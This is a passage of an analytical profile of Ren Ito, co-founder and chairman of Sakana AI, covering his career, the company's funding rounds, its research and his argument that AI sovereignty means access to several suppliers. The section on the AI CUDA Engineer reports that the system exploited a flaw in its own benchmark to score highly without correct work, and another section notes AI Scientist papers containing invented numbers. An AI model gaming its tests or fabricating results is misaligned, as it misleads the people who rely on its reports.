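# Ren Ito of Sakana AI on sovereign AI and Japan's AI strategy

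## Ito's career and the founding and financing of Sakana AI

Ren Ito (伊藤錬) is a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo artificial intelligence company, in 2023 with the researchers David Ha and Llion Jones. He was its chief operating officer through 2025 and is now its chairman. According to *Commissioner — Ren Ito*, a profile from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he also sits on Japan's Growth Strategy Council, which advises the prime minister on AI and semiconductors. He therefore argues about Japan's AI strategy both as an adviser to the government and as an executive of a company that sells to it.

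A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sovereign AI means a country's ability to develop, run or reliably obtain advanced AI on terms it accepts, though people often use the phrase to mean only the ability to develop it.

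### From the Foreign Ministry to Stability AI

*登壇者プロフィール*, a speaker's profile from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives (東京大学未来ビジョン研究センター), gives the clearest dated account of Ito's career. Ito joined the Foreign Ministry in 2001, the year he finished his law degree at the same university. He served at the embassy in the United States, then worked in Tokyo on US–Japan security and the Japan–EU economic partnership negotiations, and he interpreted for the prime minister. In 2011 he moved to the World Bank in Washington. In 2015 he left for Mercari, which runs Japan's best-known second-hand marketplace app, as the executive officer in charge of its global business. In 2022 he became chief operating officer of Stability AI, the British company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a year later he co-founded Sakana AI. He also has graduate degrees from New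 York University's law school and from Stanford, and is licensed to practise law in New York.

Other biographies don't fully match this one. The note at the end of *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025), an interview with the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), puts him at the World Bank for 11 years, which cannot fit between a ministry career that began in 2001 and a job at Mercari in 2015. My best guess is that this is a mistranslation of "from 2011", and the Japanese profile is safer to rely on. The ITU's figure of 15 years as a diplomat is easier to reconcile with these dates if it includes his time at the World Bank, when he represented Japan on the bank's board. Firstpost lists him among Sakana AI's "former Google researchers", which describes his two co-founders but not him.

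Of Ito's earlier jobs, the one at Mercari is probably the most relevant to what followed. He ran the European arm of the company, which was Japan's first unicorn (a private company worth more than $1 billion). Les Rencontres Économiques' conference biography, *Ren ITO*, credits him with orchestrating Mercari's stock market listing at a $6 billion valuation, while the ITU says he played a key role in it. Either way, he had seen a Japanese start-up through from private funding to a public listing before he helped to found one. His time at Stability AI was relevant too, since two of the nine people whom Sakana AI named as its founding team, Takuya Akiba and Makoto Shing, had also worked there.

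Ito went from COO to chairman between late 2025 and the start of July 2026, more likely after mid-February than before. Photo captions on Sakana AI's blog give his title as COO in the announcements of its 2025 deals with MUFG Bank and Daiwa Securities. The American investor Salesforce Ventures published its reasons for investing, *AI That Works for Japanese Enterprises* (2026), on 17 February 2026. Its page on the company also lists him as COO, although investors do not always keep such pages current. By early July 2026, Sakana AI (2026) called him chairman in a notice about his seat on the UN commission.

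Ito remains active in leading Sakana AI as its chairman. The company's website lists both Ha and Ito as its representatives. In a Japanese post on its news feed on 30 November 2026, the company called Ito 社長 (president) and announced that he would also head a new defence subsidiary.

### Three founders, two kinds of work

Ha, the chief executive, traded derivatives at Goldman Sachs in Tokyo and rose to head of interest-rate trading. He said on the venture firm Lux Capital's podcast that he spent his lunch breaks reading machine-learning papers in a library above the trading floor and posted his experiments on an anonymous blog named after a cut of tuna. He later led the Google Brain research team in Tokyo. Jones, the chief technology officer, co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need" with seven others. The paper introduced the Transformer, the design on which today's large language models are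 based.

In the JST interview, published in March 2025, Ito described how the founders divide their work. He separated a "vision for development", which means finding new ways to make AI models, from a "vision for use cases", which means solving problems with them. He argued that forcing the two together is a common mistake, because a laboratory that looks only at applications may end its best research early, while an industry without applications will disappoint everyone. The founders split the roles and try to keep them in balance. Ito did not say who does what, but it is fairly clear from the public record. He appears in photographs with the bank presidents and speaks to the ministries, while Ha and Jones have the research reputations that attract other researchers.

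Sakana AI gives July 2023 as its founding date, but its representative told a government committee in 2025 that the three founders started work in December 2023. The Japan Times reported in April 2024 that the company had ten people and a government grant of supercomputer time.

### Pricing first, Japan last

That committee, part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), met on 13 February 2025 to discuss start-up policy, and Ito sent a video. The minutes, METI's *第６回 産業構造審議会 イノベーション・環境分科会 イノベーション小委員会 議事録* (2025), contain his most detailed public explanation of how he financed the company. He presented the order of the investors as a deliberate strategy.

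Sakana AI went to Silicon Valley investors first so that they would set its valuation. Ito wanted the technology valued for its worldwide reach and not just its use in Japanese, and he saw no other way to achieve that. He gave the example of Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI, which he said came in as lead investor.

Ito wanted to approach Japanese investors straight after that, since the company meant to do business in Japan, but he held off to get one more endorsement from abroad, this time from an operating company rather than a fund. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers train on, accepted the unicorn valuation and invested what Ito called a considerable sum.

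He brought in Japanese companies only after that, and chose them for the work they might do with Sakana. All three of Japan's megabanks invested, and he says they were joined by one leading company from each of several industries, including life insurance, non-life insurance, airlines, trading houses and IT services. The plan was to apply world-class technology to real problems supplied by the Japanese shareholders, and to grow the business from that work. METI (2025) also published the company's slides, one of which shows an arrow from the megabanks' investment to the word 協業 (collaboration).

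The reasoning makes more sense given how little there was to value. At the same meeting, Sakana AI's representative said that the business had not started yet and that the company mainly did research and published papers. With no revenue to look at, a Japanese bank would have had to judge the research itself or trust someone who already had, and Ito arranged for the latter.

Ito's account of Khosla as "lead investor" is mostly accurate for the Series A, the company's second round, but less so for the financing as a whole. Lux Capital led the $30 million seed round, according to both Lux and Sakana AI's announcement of that round, which credits Khosla with "strong backing". Khosla led the Series A jointly with New Enterprise Associates and Lux, according to Sakana AI's *Announcing Our Series A* (2024). Ito can fairly be read as meaning the Series A, since he was talking about the price that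 made the company a unicorn, but he leaves out the other two lead investors.

Ito's account also simplifies the order in which investors joined. The telecoms groups NTT and KDDI and the electronics group Sony all invested in the seed round, before Nvidia invested and before Sakana had a unicorn valuation. His account does match the order within the Series A. McKay reported in *Sakana AI Expands Series A to $200 Million* that the megabanks and other Japanese companies joined a few weeks after a first announcement of more than $100 million. By these figures, the later investors supplied less than half of the round.

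Sakana AI never strictly kept to "one company per industry". NEC and Fujitsu, both large IT services companies, invested in the same round. Two days before the METI meeting, according to the company's representative there, Nippon Life and Meiji Yasuda Life also invested, bringing the number of life insurers to three with Dai-ichi. Sakana AI seems to have used the policy to gain access to companies, then dropped it once more investors wanted to come in.

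### The rounds and the later investors

| Round | Announced | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | January 2024 | $30m (¥4.5bn) | about $200m | Lux (lead), Khosla, NTT, KDDI, Sony |
| Series A | September 2024 | about $200m (¥30bn) | about $1.5bn | New Enterprise Associates, Khosla and Lux (leads), Nvidia, the three megabanks |
| Series B | November 2025, enlarged by April 2026 | ¥32bn ($200m) | about ¥432bn ($2.7bn) | MUFG, Khosla, Macquarie, In-Q-Tel, Google, Citi, Salesforce Ventures |

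The two earlier valuations are the least certain figures. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Invests In Japan Start-Up Sakana AI* gives the first as the company's value before the Series A, and the second comes from a news aggregator, ChainCatcher's *Japanese AI startup Sakana raises $214 million*. If both are about right, Sakana's valuation rose more than sevenfold in eight months. The company had almost no business during that time, so investors were betting on the founders and their papers.

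The Series B figures are firmer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported ¥20 billion ($135 million) when the company first announced the round. Sakana AI then kept the round open, and on 9 April 2026 it reported a total of ¥32 billion for the round and about ¥66 billion ($412 million) raised since its founding. Google, Citi and Salesforce Ventures joined during this extension. Google invested in January 2026, and MLex's *Japan's Sakana AI announces Google partnership, sets finance, govt as targets* (2026) notes that the amount was undisclosed.

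By then Ito's plan to turn shareholders into collaborators had produced some results. MUFG, Japan's largest banking group, invested in the Series A, signed a multi-year partnership through its main bank in 2025 and invested again in the Series B. Sakana AI also signed a memorandum with the regional group Hokkoku Financial Holdings, and agreed with Daiwa Securities to build AI for advising clients on all their assets. The Daiwa deal may be better evidence of demand than the MUFG partnership, because a shareholder has an extra reason to buy from the company and Daiwa does not appear on Sakana AI's published list of investors.

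### A national champion with American shareholders

That list names 21 Japanese investors and 20 overseas ones, most of them American, with "and others" after each group. It gives no percentages, so it doesn't show who could outvote whom, and the American stakes may be small. Even so, it is an odd list for a company that says it is building Japan's sovereign AI.

One of Sakana AI's shareholders is In-Q-Tel, which the company's Japanese announcement describes as the US government's strategic investment body. When Sakana AI set up its defence subsidiary in November 2026, it argued that a growing number of critical defence technologies must be "developed, owned, and operated at home". The announcement promises strong governance and strict protection of classified information, and a separate subsidiary is a sensible place for both, but it doesn't explain how the parent company's foreign shareholders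 are compatible with the argument for domestic ownership.

Google is an investor in Sakana AI, but it probably matters more as a supplier. Under the January 2026 partnership, Sakana AI builds products on Google's Gemini and Gemma models and uses Google's platform to serve banks and government bodies that need tight control of their data. Google therefore runs the platform for some of Sakana AI's most sensitive work. A supplier can raise prices, change its terms or withdraw a model, whereas a minority shareholder can usually do little alone.

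Ito sought out foreign shareholders and did not treat them as a problem in either the METI video or the JST interview. He came closest to addressing the issue in the interview, where he noted that people often call for "homegrown AI" on security grounds and answered that the ability to develop AI matters more. His aim was "a company with world-class technology that just happens to be in Japan". In its Series A announcement, the company emphasized the alliance, referring to technologies to help "Japan and its allies". Its American backers also liked the national theme. Vinod Khosla predicted in the seed announcement that most sovereign nations would want their own models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to countries building such models, praised sovereign AI in the Series A announcement.

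If sovereignty requires Japanese ownership, Sakana's financing undercut it from the first round. But if it requires skilled people and working technology in Tokyo, foreign money helped pay for both, and Ito seems to have used that money well by bringing in investors in the order he did.

Jiji Press, in *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026), reported on 10 November that Sakana AI had begun preparing to go public and was considering exchanges in Japan and the United States. The company replied that it had no near-term plans to list and that its priority was to become Japan's national AI champion, according to 王 (2026), in *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Guancha. The same article cites an estimate from Nikkei Asia that a listing could value Sakana AI above Mercari, Ito's former employer, which was then worth about ¥680 billion.

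## How Ito says a small laboratory can compete with frontier developers

Sakana AI has far less money and computing power than the frontier developers. Ito says a small laboratory can compete by choosing its research directions slightly earlier than they do and hiring people who would rather work on those. He made this case in his February 2025 video for the METI committee and in the JST interview, which he evidently gave in late 2024, a few months before it appeared in English.

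### Six months ahead

In METI's minutes, Ito describes the standard view of AI as "the bigger, the better," meaning that larger models perform better. He said that Sakana AI had taken the opposite position from the start, and gave as examples joining small models together and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation is an odd example, because somebody has to build the large model first. It makes a large model's abilities cheaper to use, but it doesn't show that large models are unnecessary.

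Ito had made a different case in London in March 2024. *Generative AI and the creation of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a notice for his talk from the Embassy of Japan in the UK, summarised his view that competitive advantage comes from customising models for their users, not from their size. It introduced him as an investor and did not mention Sakana AI. A good software consultancy could succeed by customising models. By February 2025 he was promising distinctive technology that could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is much harder to deliver.

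Ito's method is mostly about timing. He told JST that researchers need a direction that is "different but not too different", and that Sakana AI aims to be six months early, not three years. If an idea is too strange, nobody wants to work on it. Since any one idea may fail, the founders take a portfolio approach. If they see ten promising areas, they bring in one expert for each and hope for a breakthrough in one.

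Six months is a short lead, and Ito is willing to give up part of it. He described open source as "give and take", in which Sakana AI releases what it makes because it builds on what others have released. A larger developer can therefore read the paper, copy the code and put more people on the problem, so the strategy works only if Sakana AI keeps finding new directions.

The bets also look less independent than "ten areas" suggests. Sakana AI's 2026 statement *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists six projects as one line of work leading to AI that improves how AI is built. In most of them, a language model proposes many variations of a program or an idea, and an automatic test determines which to keep. This method fails in any project where the test is faulty.

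### Recruiting against Silicon Valley

Ito told the METI committee that recruiting was both the company's most important resource and its hardest problem. Its staff was then about half Japanese and half foreign, and included engineers who had moved from OpenAI in the United States and Google DeepMind in Britain. He tells candidates from the outset that Sakana AI is not trying to build the best Japanese-language model, and he credited that message with the even split. A researcher in London would have little reason to move to work on a model that is excellent only in Japanese.

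He also prefers to contrast Silicon Valley with the rest of the world, rather than Japan with other countries. He roughly estimates that Silicon Valley has 70% of the world's AI talent and that a few other centres have 10% each. He named Paris, London and Toronto, and argued that Tokyo could join them. On this view, Sakana AI only needs to attract some of the people who don't want to live in California.

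Ito's evidence is his own company's experience, and other explanations fit it too. Researchers may have come for Ha and Jones, and Ito told JST that Jones's presence was a draw. Ha, in an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, credited Japan's "soft power" with attracting engineers. Sota Omura, who joined in 2025 and now runs product development, gave a more practical reason in Sakana AI's *From Japan, Products the World Will Use*. He said the Japanese offices of foreign technology companies mostly sell products designed elsewhere, while Sakana AI makes its decisions in Tokyo.

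### Merging models instead of training them

Evolutionary Model Merge, which Sakana AI released in March 2024, is the best support for Ito's position. Model merging combines the parameters or layers of existing models into a new one, without training from scratch. Hobbyists had been choosing the combinations by intuition. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good ones.

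They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They took one model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at mathematics in English, all descended from the same open-weight model, Mistral 7B. The main search then went as follows:

1. Subtract Mistral's parameters from those of each model. The difference, called a task vector, captures what the later training changed.
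2. Choose two numbers for each model: the share of its changes to keep and the weight to give them. Where the models would push a parameter in opposite directions, keep only the changes that agree with the overall direction.
3. Add the weighted changes back to Mistral. In its simplest form the sum is θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃, where θ stands for a model's parameters, τ for a task vector and λ for its weight.
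4. Test the merged model on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese.
5. Let an evolutionary algorithm propose new settings based on the ones that scored well. Repeat for 1,000 trials and keep the best.

The search took so little compute because the algorithm had only six numbers to set. A second search kept the parameters fixed and rearranged the layers. It laid out the two models' combined 64 layers in order, three times, and decided whether to use or skip the layer at each of the 192 positions. It also adjusted the strength of the signal passing between layers that had not originally been adjacent. The best model came from applying both searches in turn.

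Akiba and colleagues tested the results on 250 different problems:

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 7 billion | 9.6% |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 7 billion | 18.4% |
| Abel (mathematics) | 7 billion | 30.0% |
| Merged, parameters only | 7 billion | 52.0% |
| Merged, layers only | 10 billion | 36.4% |
| Merged, both | 10 billion | 55.2% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 18.0% |
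| GPT-3.5 | not given | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 | not given | 78.8% |

The comparison with Llama 2 is the most striking but probably the least informative. Llama 2 is a general model, so the test compared a specialist with a generalist as well as a small model with a large one. An answer also counted only if the reasoning was in Japanese, which lowered the scores of the two mathematics models. Comparisons with other ways of using the same source models are fairer. Fine-tuning one of them on the same 1,069 problems scored 43.2% at best, and the same merging technique with standard settings scored 35.2%. The search therefore added about 17 points to the standard merge, a large gain for so little computing.

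Ito told the METI committee that work of this kind had shown the limits of "the bigger, the better". That claim goes too far, because GPT-4 was still more than 23 points ahead of the best merged model, and the models used in the merge had been expensive to develop. The Japanese model alone had required additional training on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of Japanese text. Ito was more modest with JST, where he said that others had created all the features of Evolutionary Model Merge. A small laboratory can get a good specialist model cheaply this way, as long as others keep releasing good models to merge.

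The method soon lost its lead, roughly as one would expect from Ito's six months. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work from 2024 in which a different search technique found merges of competitive quality with far fewer trials.

### The AI Scientist

In August 2024 Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia released a system that carries out machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A person supplies the code for a small working experiment. A language model proposes ideas for extending it, rates them, and searches a database of papers to discard any that are too close to published work. A coding assistant then changes the code and runs up to five rounds of experiments, retrying each failed one up to four times. The system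 keeps notes, draws graphs, fills in a conference paper template section by section and looks up references. Finally, another program reviews the paper.

Each paper cost less than $15. Lu and colleagues reported that their own automated reviewer rated some of them good enough for a top machine-learning conference. On real submissions, that reviewer accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers.

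Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tried the system on their own field, recommendation software. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system labelled well-known techniques as new, and some of its papers contained invented numbers. Beel and his colleagues compared the papers to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". But they were impressed that a complete paper cost $6 to $15 and took three and a half hours of human work. Takagi and Maruyama (2024), in *"The AI Scientist" and some metascientific considerations*, pointed out that people still chose the research field and supplied the basic code and first ideas.

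The second version no longer needs the starting code. It tries several versions of an experiment in parallel, repairs the ones that fail and develops the most promising. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *The AI Scientist-v2*. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, but the researchers withdrew it as they had agreed in advance. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

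The researchers picked three of the roughly 40 ideas the system produced, ran each several times, and submitted the best paper from each. Nobody edited the text or the code, but because of this selection, the result shows only that the system can produce an acceptable paper, not how often it does. The $15 figure is for the first version, and a submitted paper from the second probably cost more, given the discarded runs. Yamada and colleagues found that about 57% of the successful paper's test data overlapped with its training data, a serious flaw that the workshop's reviewers don't seem to have noticed.

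Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe their system in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, which *Nature* published on 26 March 2026. They state that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's higher standard.

Unlike Ha, who is an author of all these papers, Ito is not an author of any. The grand claims, such as "the beginning of a new era in scientific discovery", come from the research team. Ito presented the system at an event in Tokyo in December 2024, and he told JST that, like Evolutionary Model Merge, it was assembled from features that others had created. The system is a strong example of his timing, because Sakana AI released it six months before Google announced its own AI co-scientist in February 2025.

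### The AI CUDA Engineer

The third project could have helped a small laboratory most directly. A kernel is a short program that tells a graphics chip how to do one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but writing them by hand takes rare skill. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels for Nvidia's chips and an evolutionary search to speed them up. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on Hackster, reported that the company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. PyTorch is the standard software for building models. The original report, whose corresponding author was Lange, called its collection of kernels "verified".

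Outside programmers tested the kernels within days. One of them measured code that ran three times slower, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a TechCrunch report reposted on the blog Kowatek. On 22 February the company admitted that the system had found a way to "cheat". It had exploited a fault in Sakana AI's own test, so some kernels scored highly without doing the work correctly. In a post reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a page of notes on the project, the company thanked the outside user who had exposed the problem.

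Ha told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results suggested the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's summary of the Nikkei report, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100% gain doubles a kernel's speed, so the top of the new range was well below the bottom of the old one.

I found no comment by Ito on the correction. His METI video predates it by nine days and his JST interview is older still, so neither could have addressed it.

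The error was the company's, but the idea was sound. Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, reported the fault and still predicted that a kernel optimised by AI would be in wide use by the end of that year. In May 2026 SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, reported that its fully autonomous agent had won one category of a kernel-writing contest, ahead of the group's own human-assisted entry. Sakana AI had picked a good direction early, as Ito recommends, but then announced a result it had not checked well enough. A strategy of being first by a few months may make that mistake more likely. The mistake is especially damaging for Ito, who told the METI committee that the company attracts engineers through its results as well as its vision.

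### Did the gains from scale slow down?

Ito told JST that the gains from adding data and computing power had begun to slow around mid-2024. He said the field was turning towards models that interact with one another to reason better. He expected 2025 to be the year of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

Ito was largely right about where the field was going. Developers put much more effort into reasoning and agents, and Sakana AI had started on both early. But the shift did little to weaken the largest developers. In late 2026 they still make the most capable models, which are far stronger than the ones he was talking about. Reasoning and agents also use a lot of computing power, so the companies with the most chips kept their advantage.

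Sakana AI's own research also suggests this. Lu and colleagues ran the AI Scientist on a series of models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer models produced better papers. Papers also improved when the system could use more computing power on each one. The automated reviewer graded the papers, so the results deserve some caution, but Sakana AI called the improvement with newer models "a clear scaling law" when it announced the *Nature* paper. The second version of the AI Scientist runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researcher Shane Gu made a similar complaint about the AI CUDA Engineer, saying that it only called on other companies' models.

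Sakana AI now makes its case more carefully than Ito did. In its 2026 statement, the company promises "progress through ideas, not just compute" and argues that a country with Japan's resources has to make its methods efficient. But the evidence it gives is mixed. It credits the victory of its ALE-Agent system over 804 human programmers in a contest partly to "massive inference-time scaling", which means using a great deal of computing power while solving the problem. A few paragraphs later, it says the system won "not by burning more inference".

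Ito's rejection of "the bigger, the better" has not held up if taken literally, but a weaker version has. A small laboratory can do original and useful work on top of large models that it didn't pay to train, and it benefits when those models improve. Sakana AI's product Fugu applies this idea commercially by dividing work among other companies' models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* compares the product with Anthropic's best models.

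### From papers to products

Ito helped move Sakana AI from research and custom projects towards its own products. According to Omura, he and some younger colleagues began discussing possible products on their own initiative around the summer of 2025. Ito then approached Omura about how model development should fit into the company's business. Omura presented a plan, and the group began to work partly independently. In February 2026, it became a separate team under Omura.

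In an interview that the company published, Omura said that Ito raised the business question and that Ha, who wanted 2026 to be the year Sakana AI shipped products, pushed for quick releases. The company launched Sakana Chat in March, followed by the research service Marlin, Fugu and Sakana Translate.

The products are slightly at odds with what Ito tells recruits. Chat and Translate both run on Namazu, a model that Sakana AI has trained further to suit the Japanese context, and Omura wants Chat to feel as natural to use as ChatGPT. Ito could fairly reply that he was describing Sakana AI's research ambitions, not everything it would sell. But the company's first product for the general public competes directly with those of the largest developers, and when Omura gave the interview, his team had about fifteen people and had not yet set up marketing or sales.

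## Ito's case for sovereign AI: options, not ownership

Ito gave his fullest account of sovereignty in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (Ito, 2026), a June 2026 essay for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers. He argued that a country needs reliable access to good models from several suppliers, and enough skill to judge and combine them, rather than a frontier model of its own. The Korea Times ran the essay on 23 June, eleven days after the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models and one day after Sakana AI launched Fugu, a product that combines other companies' models.

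### The argument of the essay

On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Lushbinary's *Fugu Ultra vs Fable 5 & Mythos* (2026), a blog post from a software company, describes this as a global loss of access. Anthropic restored the models 19 days later, on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Ito published his essay during the suspension, when nobody outside the US government could know how long it would last.

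His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Countries used to assume that they could always buy access to the best models, most of them American, and compete in what they built on top. The June directive ended that assumption.
2. Governments will be tempted to respond by building a national model. But a lead in AI can vanish within months, and even a country that spends tens of billions of dollars faces daunting odds against the largest technology companies.
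3. A country should therefore aim for secure access to the best models, wherever they come from.
4. Using several suppliers provides that security, as it does for energy and semiconductors. It also deters coercion, because withholding one model achieves little if the customer can switch to another.
5. A country can only choose well if it can evaluate models independently. Ito gives this job to AI safety institutes and national cyber-security agencies.
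6. It must also combine its own data with these models and interpret the results itself, above all in areas such as defence intelligence and public health.

He concludes that sovereignty means freedom of action, which a national version of ChatGPT would not provide.

The second step can also count against Ito's argument. If competitors match the best model within months, a country that loses access to it falls only a few months behind, and the June directive looks less alarming. Ito's argument requires the lead to pass quickly among a few companies while newcomers stay shut out. That fairly describes 2026, but most of those companies are American, which is a problem for the fourth step.

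The deterrent effect of having alternatives also depends on why a government restricts a model. Alternatives weaken a threat to cut off access unless Japan makes concessions, but they don't deter a government that withdraws a model because it thinks the model is dangerous, since that government wants nothing from Japan in return.

Ito writes about the United States as a friend of the alliance. He says the first priority for Japan and other G7 members is to preserve their access, and he appeals to shared values and security interests and to the talent, infrastructure and markets that allies contribute. Later he describes trustworthy AI as an ecosystem in which access does not depend on political alignment, and says political neutrality may matter as much as performance. These positions are hard to reconcile, because in appealing to Washington he asks for special treatment on the grounds that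 Japan is politically aligned. The first could be a request for now and the second a long-term aim, but Ito does not say how they fit together.

Ito mentions China only once, when he advises middle powers (influential countries that are not superpowers) against trying to replicate American or Chinese capabilities. Access to AI "wherever it emerges" would include Chinese models if taken literally, but he never says whether Japan should use them. He also doesn't discuss open-weight models, which is a strange omission because a model that a country has already downloaded is the only kind a foreign government can't switch off.

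### Earlier versions of the argument

Parts of this argument go back to a lecture Ito gave in London on 12 March 2024. In his slides, titled *Generative AI and the Creation of Large Language Models*, he listed three tensions in AI: the lack of a "killer application", the end of "bigger the better", and geopolitics. Under geopolitics, he set out American, European and Chinese laws and policies side by side, then showed a slide on national champions. His three lessons were to build on national strategic advantages, to rethink the social contract between innovation and security, and to use "the power of allies". According to the notice from the Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation, which organised the lecture, he also stressed international cooperation.

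Ito's 2024 slides include the concern with allies but not yet the fear of losing access. One slide compares the layers of the computer industry over time and puts Sakana next to GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Claude in the layer that Windows once occupied. So Ito was then presenting his company as a maker of models alongside the largest developers.

In the JST interview a year later, Ito valued the ability to develop AI over "homegrown AI", playing down where a model comes from, as in the 2026 essay. But in the interview he was talking about people in Japan who could build AI, while by June 2026 he was mostly talking about people who could evaluate and combine AI that others had built.

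Ha seems to have made the warning about access first. In a 2025 AFP interview carried by The Standard, Ha imagined that a provider "might turn off their models" and said that a system using several models could keep working, perhaps with slightly lower performance at first. The company was making this case well before the June directive, but Ito's essay does not mention that switching could lower performance.

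### How Fugu divides the work

Orchestration means splitting a task among several models, often from different companies, and combining their answers. Fugu does this behind a single interface, so customers use it as if it were one model. Unlike model merging, orchestration doesn't need access to a model's parameters, so it also works with closed models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of Fugu.

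The standard version, called simply Fugu, picks one model for each request. A language model reads the request, but instead of writing an answer it scores the available models, and the chosen one does the work. To train it, Sakana AI ran every model several times on questions with known answers. It then turned the average scores into target shares:

p_j = exp(r_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(r_k / τ)

Here r_j is the average score of model j, and τ controls how strongly the shares favour the best model. For example, if three models get a question right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time and τ is 0.3, their target shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Fugu therefore learns to prefer the first model while still giving some weight to the second.

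A second stage of training used whole coding jobs that take many turns, and an evolutionary algorithm favoured the settings that completed the most jobs. This stage was meant to capture differences that single questions miss, since some models plan well but are unreliable at editing files or using tools. Fugu can also change models partway through a job. On one coding test it switched between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using Opus at critical debugging points.

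Fugu Ultra is slower and more elaborate. It writes a plan of up to five steps, each with an instruction, a model to carry it out, and a list of the earlier answers that model may see. In training, a plan scored 1 if it led to the right answer, 0.5 if it ran but led to a wrong answer, and 0 if the software could not read it. Without the limit on which answers each model sees, later models tend to follow the first one's path and add little.

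### What the scores show

Sakana AI names three models in the pool it used at launch: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It compared Fugu with each of them on eleven benchmarks, or standard tests:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro | Software engineering | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT) |
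| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Competitive programming | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus) |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Understanding charts | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini) |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini) |
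| τ³ Banking | Customer conversations | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus and GPT) |
| Long Context Reasoning | Long documents | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT) |
| MRCRv2 | Finding details in long texts | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT) |

Fugu Ultra beats the best single model on seven tests, ties on one and loses on three. Its average lead is about 1.5 points over whichever model is best at each test, and about 4 points over GPT-5.5 or Opus used for everything. More than half of the benefit therefore comes from sending each kind of work to the right model, which a careful customer could partly do by hand. The choice can also go wrong, as on SWE Bench Pro, where standard Fugu scored ten points below Opus, a model it could have picked every time.

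Most of the scores for single models come from the models' developers, who may have tested them under different conditions. Sakana AI also had Fugu Ultra and its three rivals improve the training of a small language model. Fugu Ultra had the lowest average error, 0.9774 against 0.9781 for the runner-up, but each system had only three runs and the results varied by more than that gap.

There is little outside evidence from the launch. The Decoder relayed reports from the company's beta users, including a developer who said that Fugu flagged more than twenty issues in code where other tools flagged about three. That result is impressive only if most of those issues were real. Build Fast with AI, which sells AI courses, reported that within a day of the launch testers found a sharp gap between the benchmark claims and real use, and that some graphics tasks took around 30 minutes. Those tests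 were also informal. Given the faulty test of the AI CUDA Engineer, a careful independent evaluation would be more useful than more benchmark results from the company.

Sakana AI changed the pool of models in later versions. Its *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points from adding newer frontier models, and says the system now beats Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning without using it. Version 2.0 matters more for Ito's argument because, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, it does not rely on "individual proprietary frontier models" and draws on open and specialised ones. It came first or joint first on five of eight benchmarks, one of them the company's own. If that description is accurate, Fugu Ultra is now much closer to what Ito's essay recommends than it was when the essay was published.

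### When suppliers fail together

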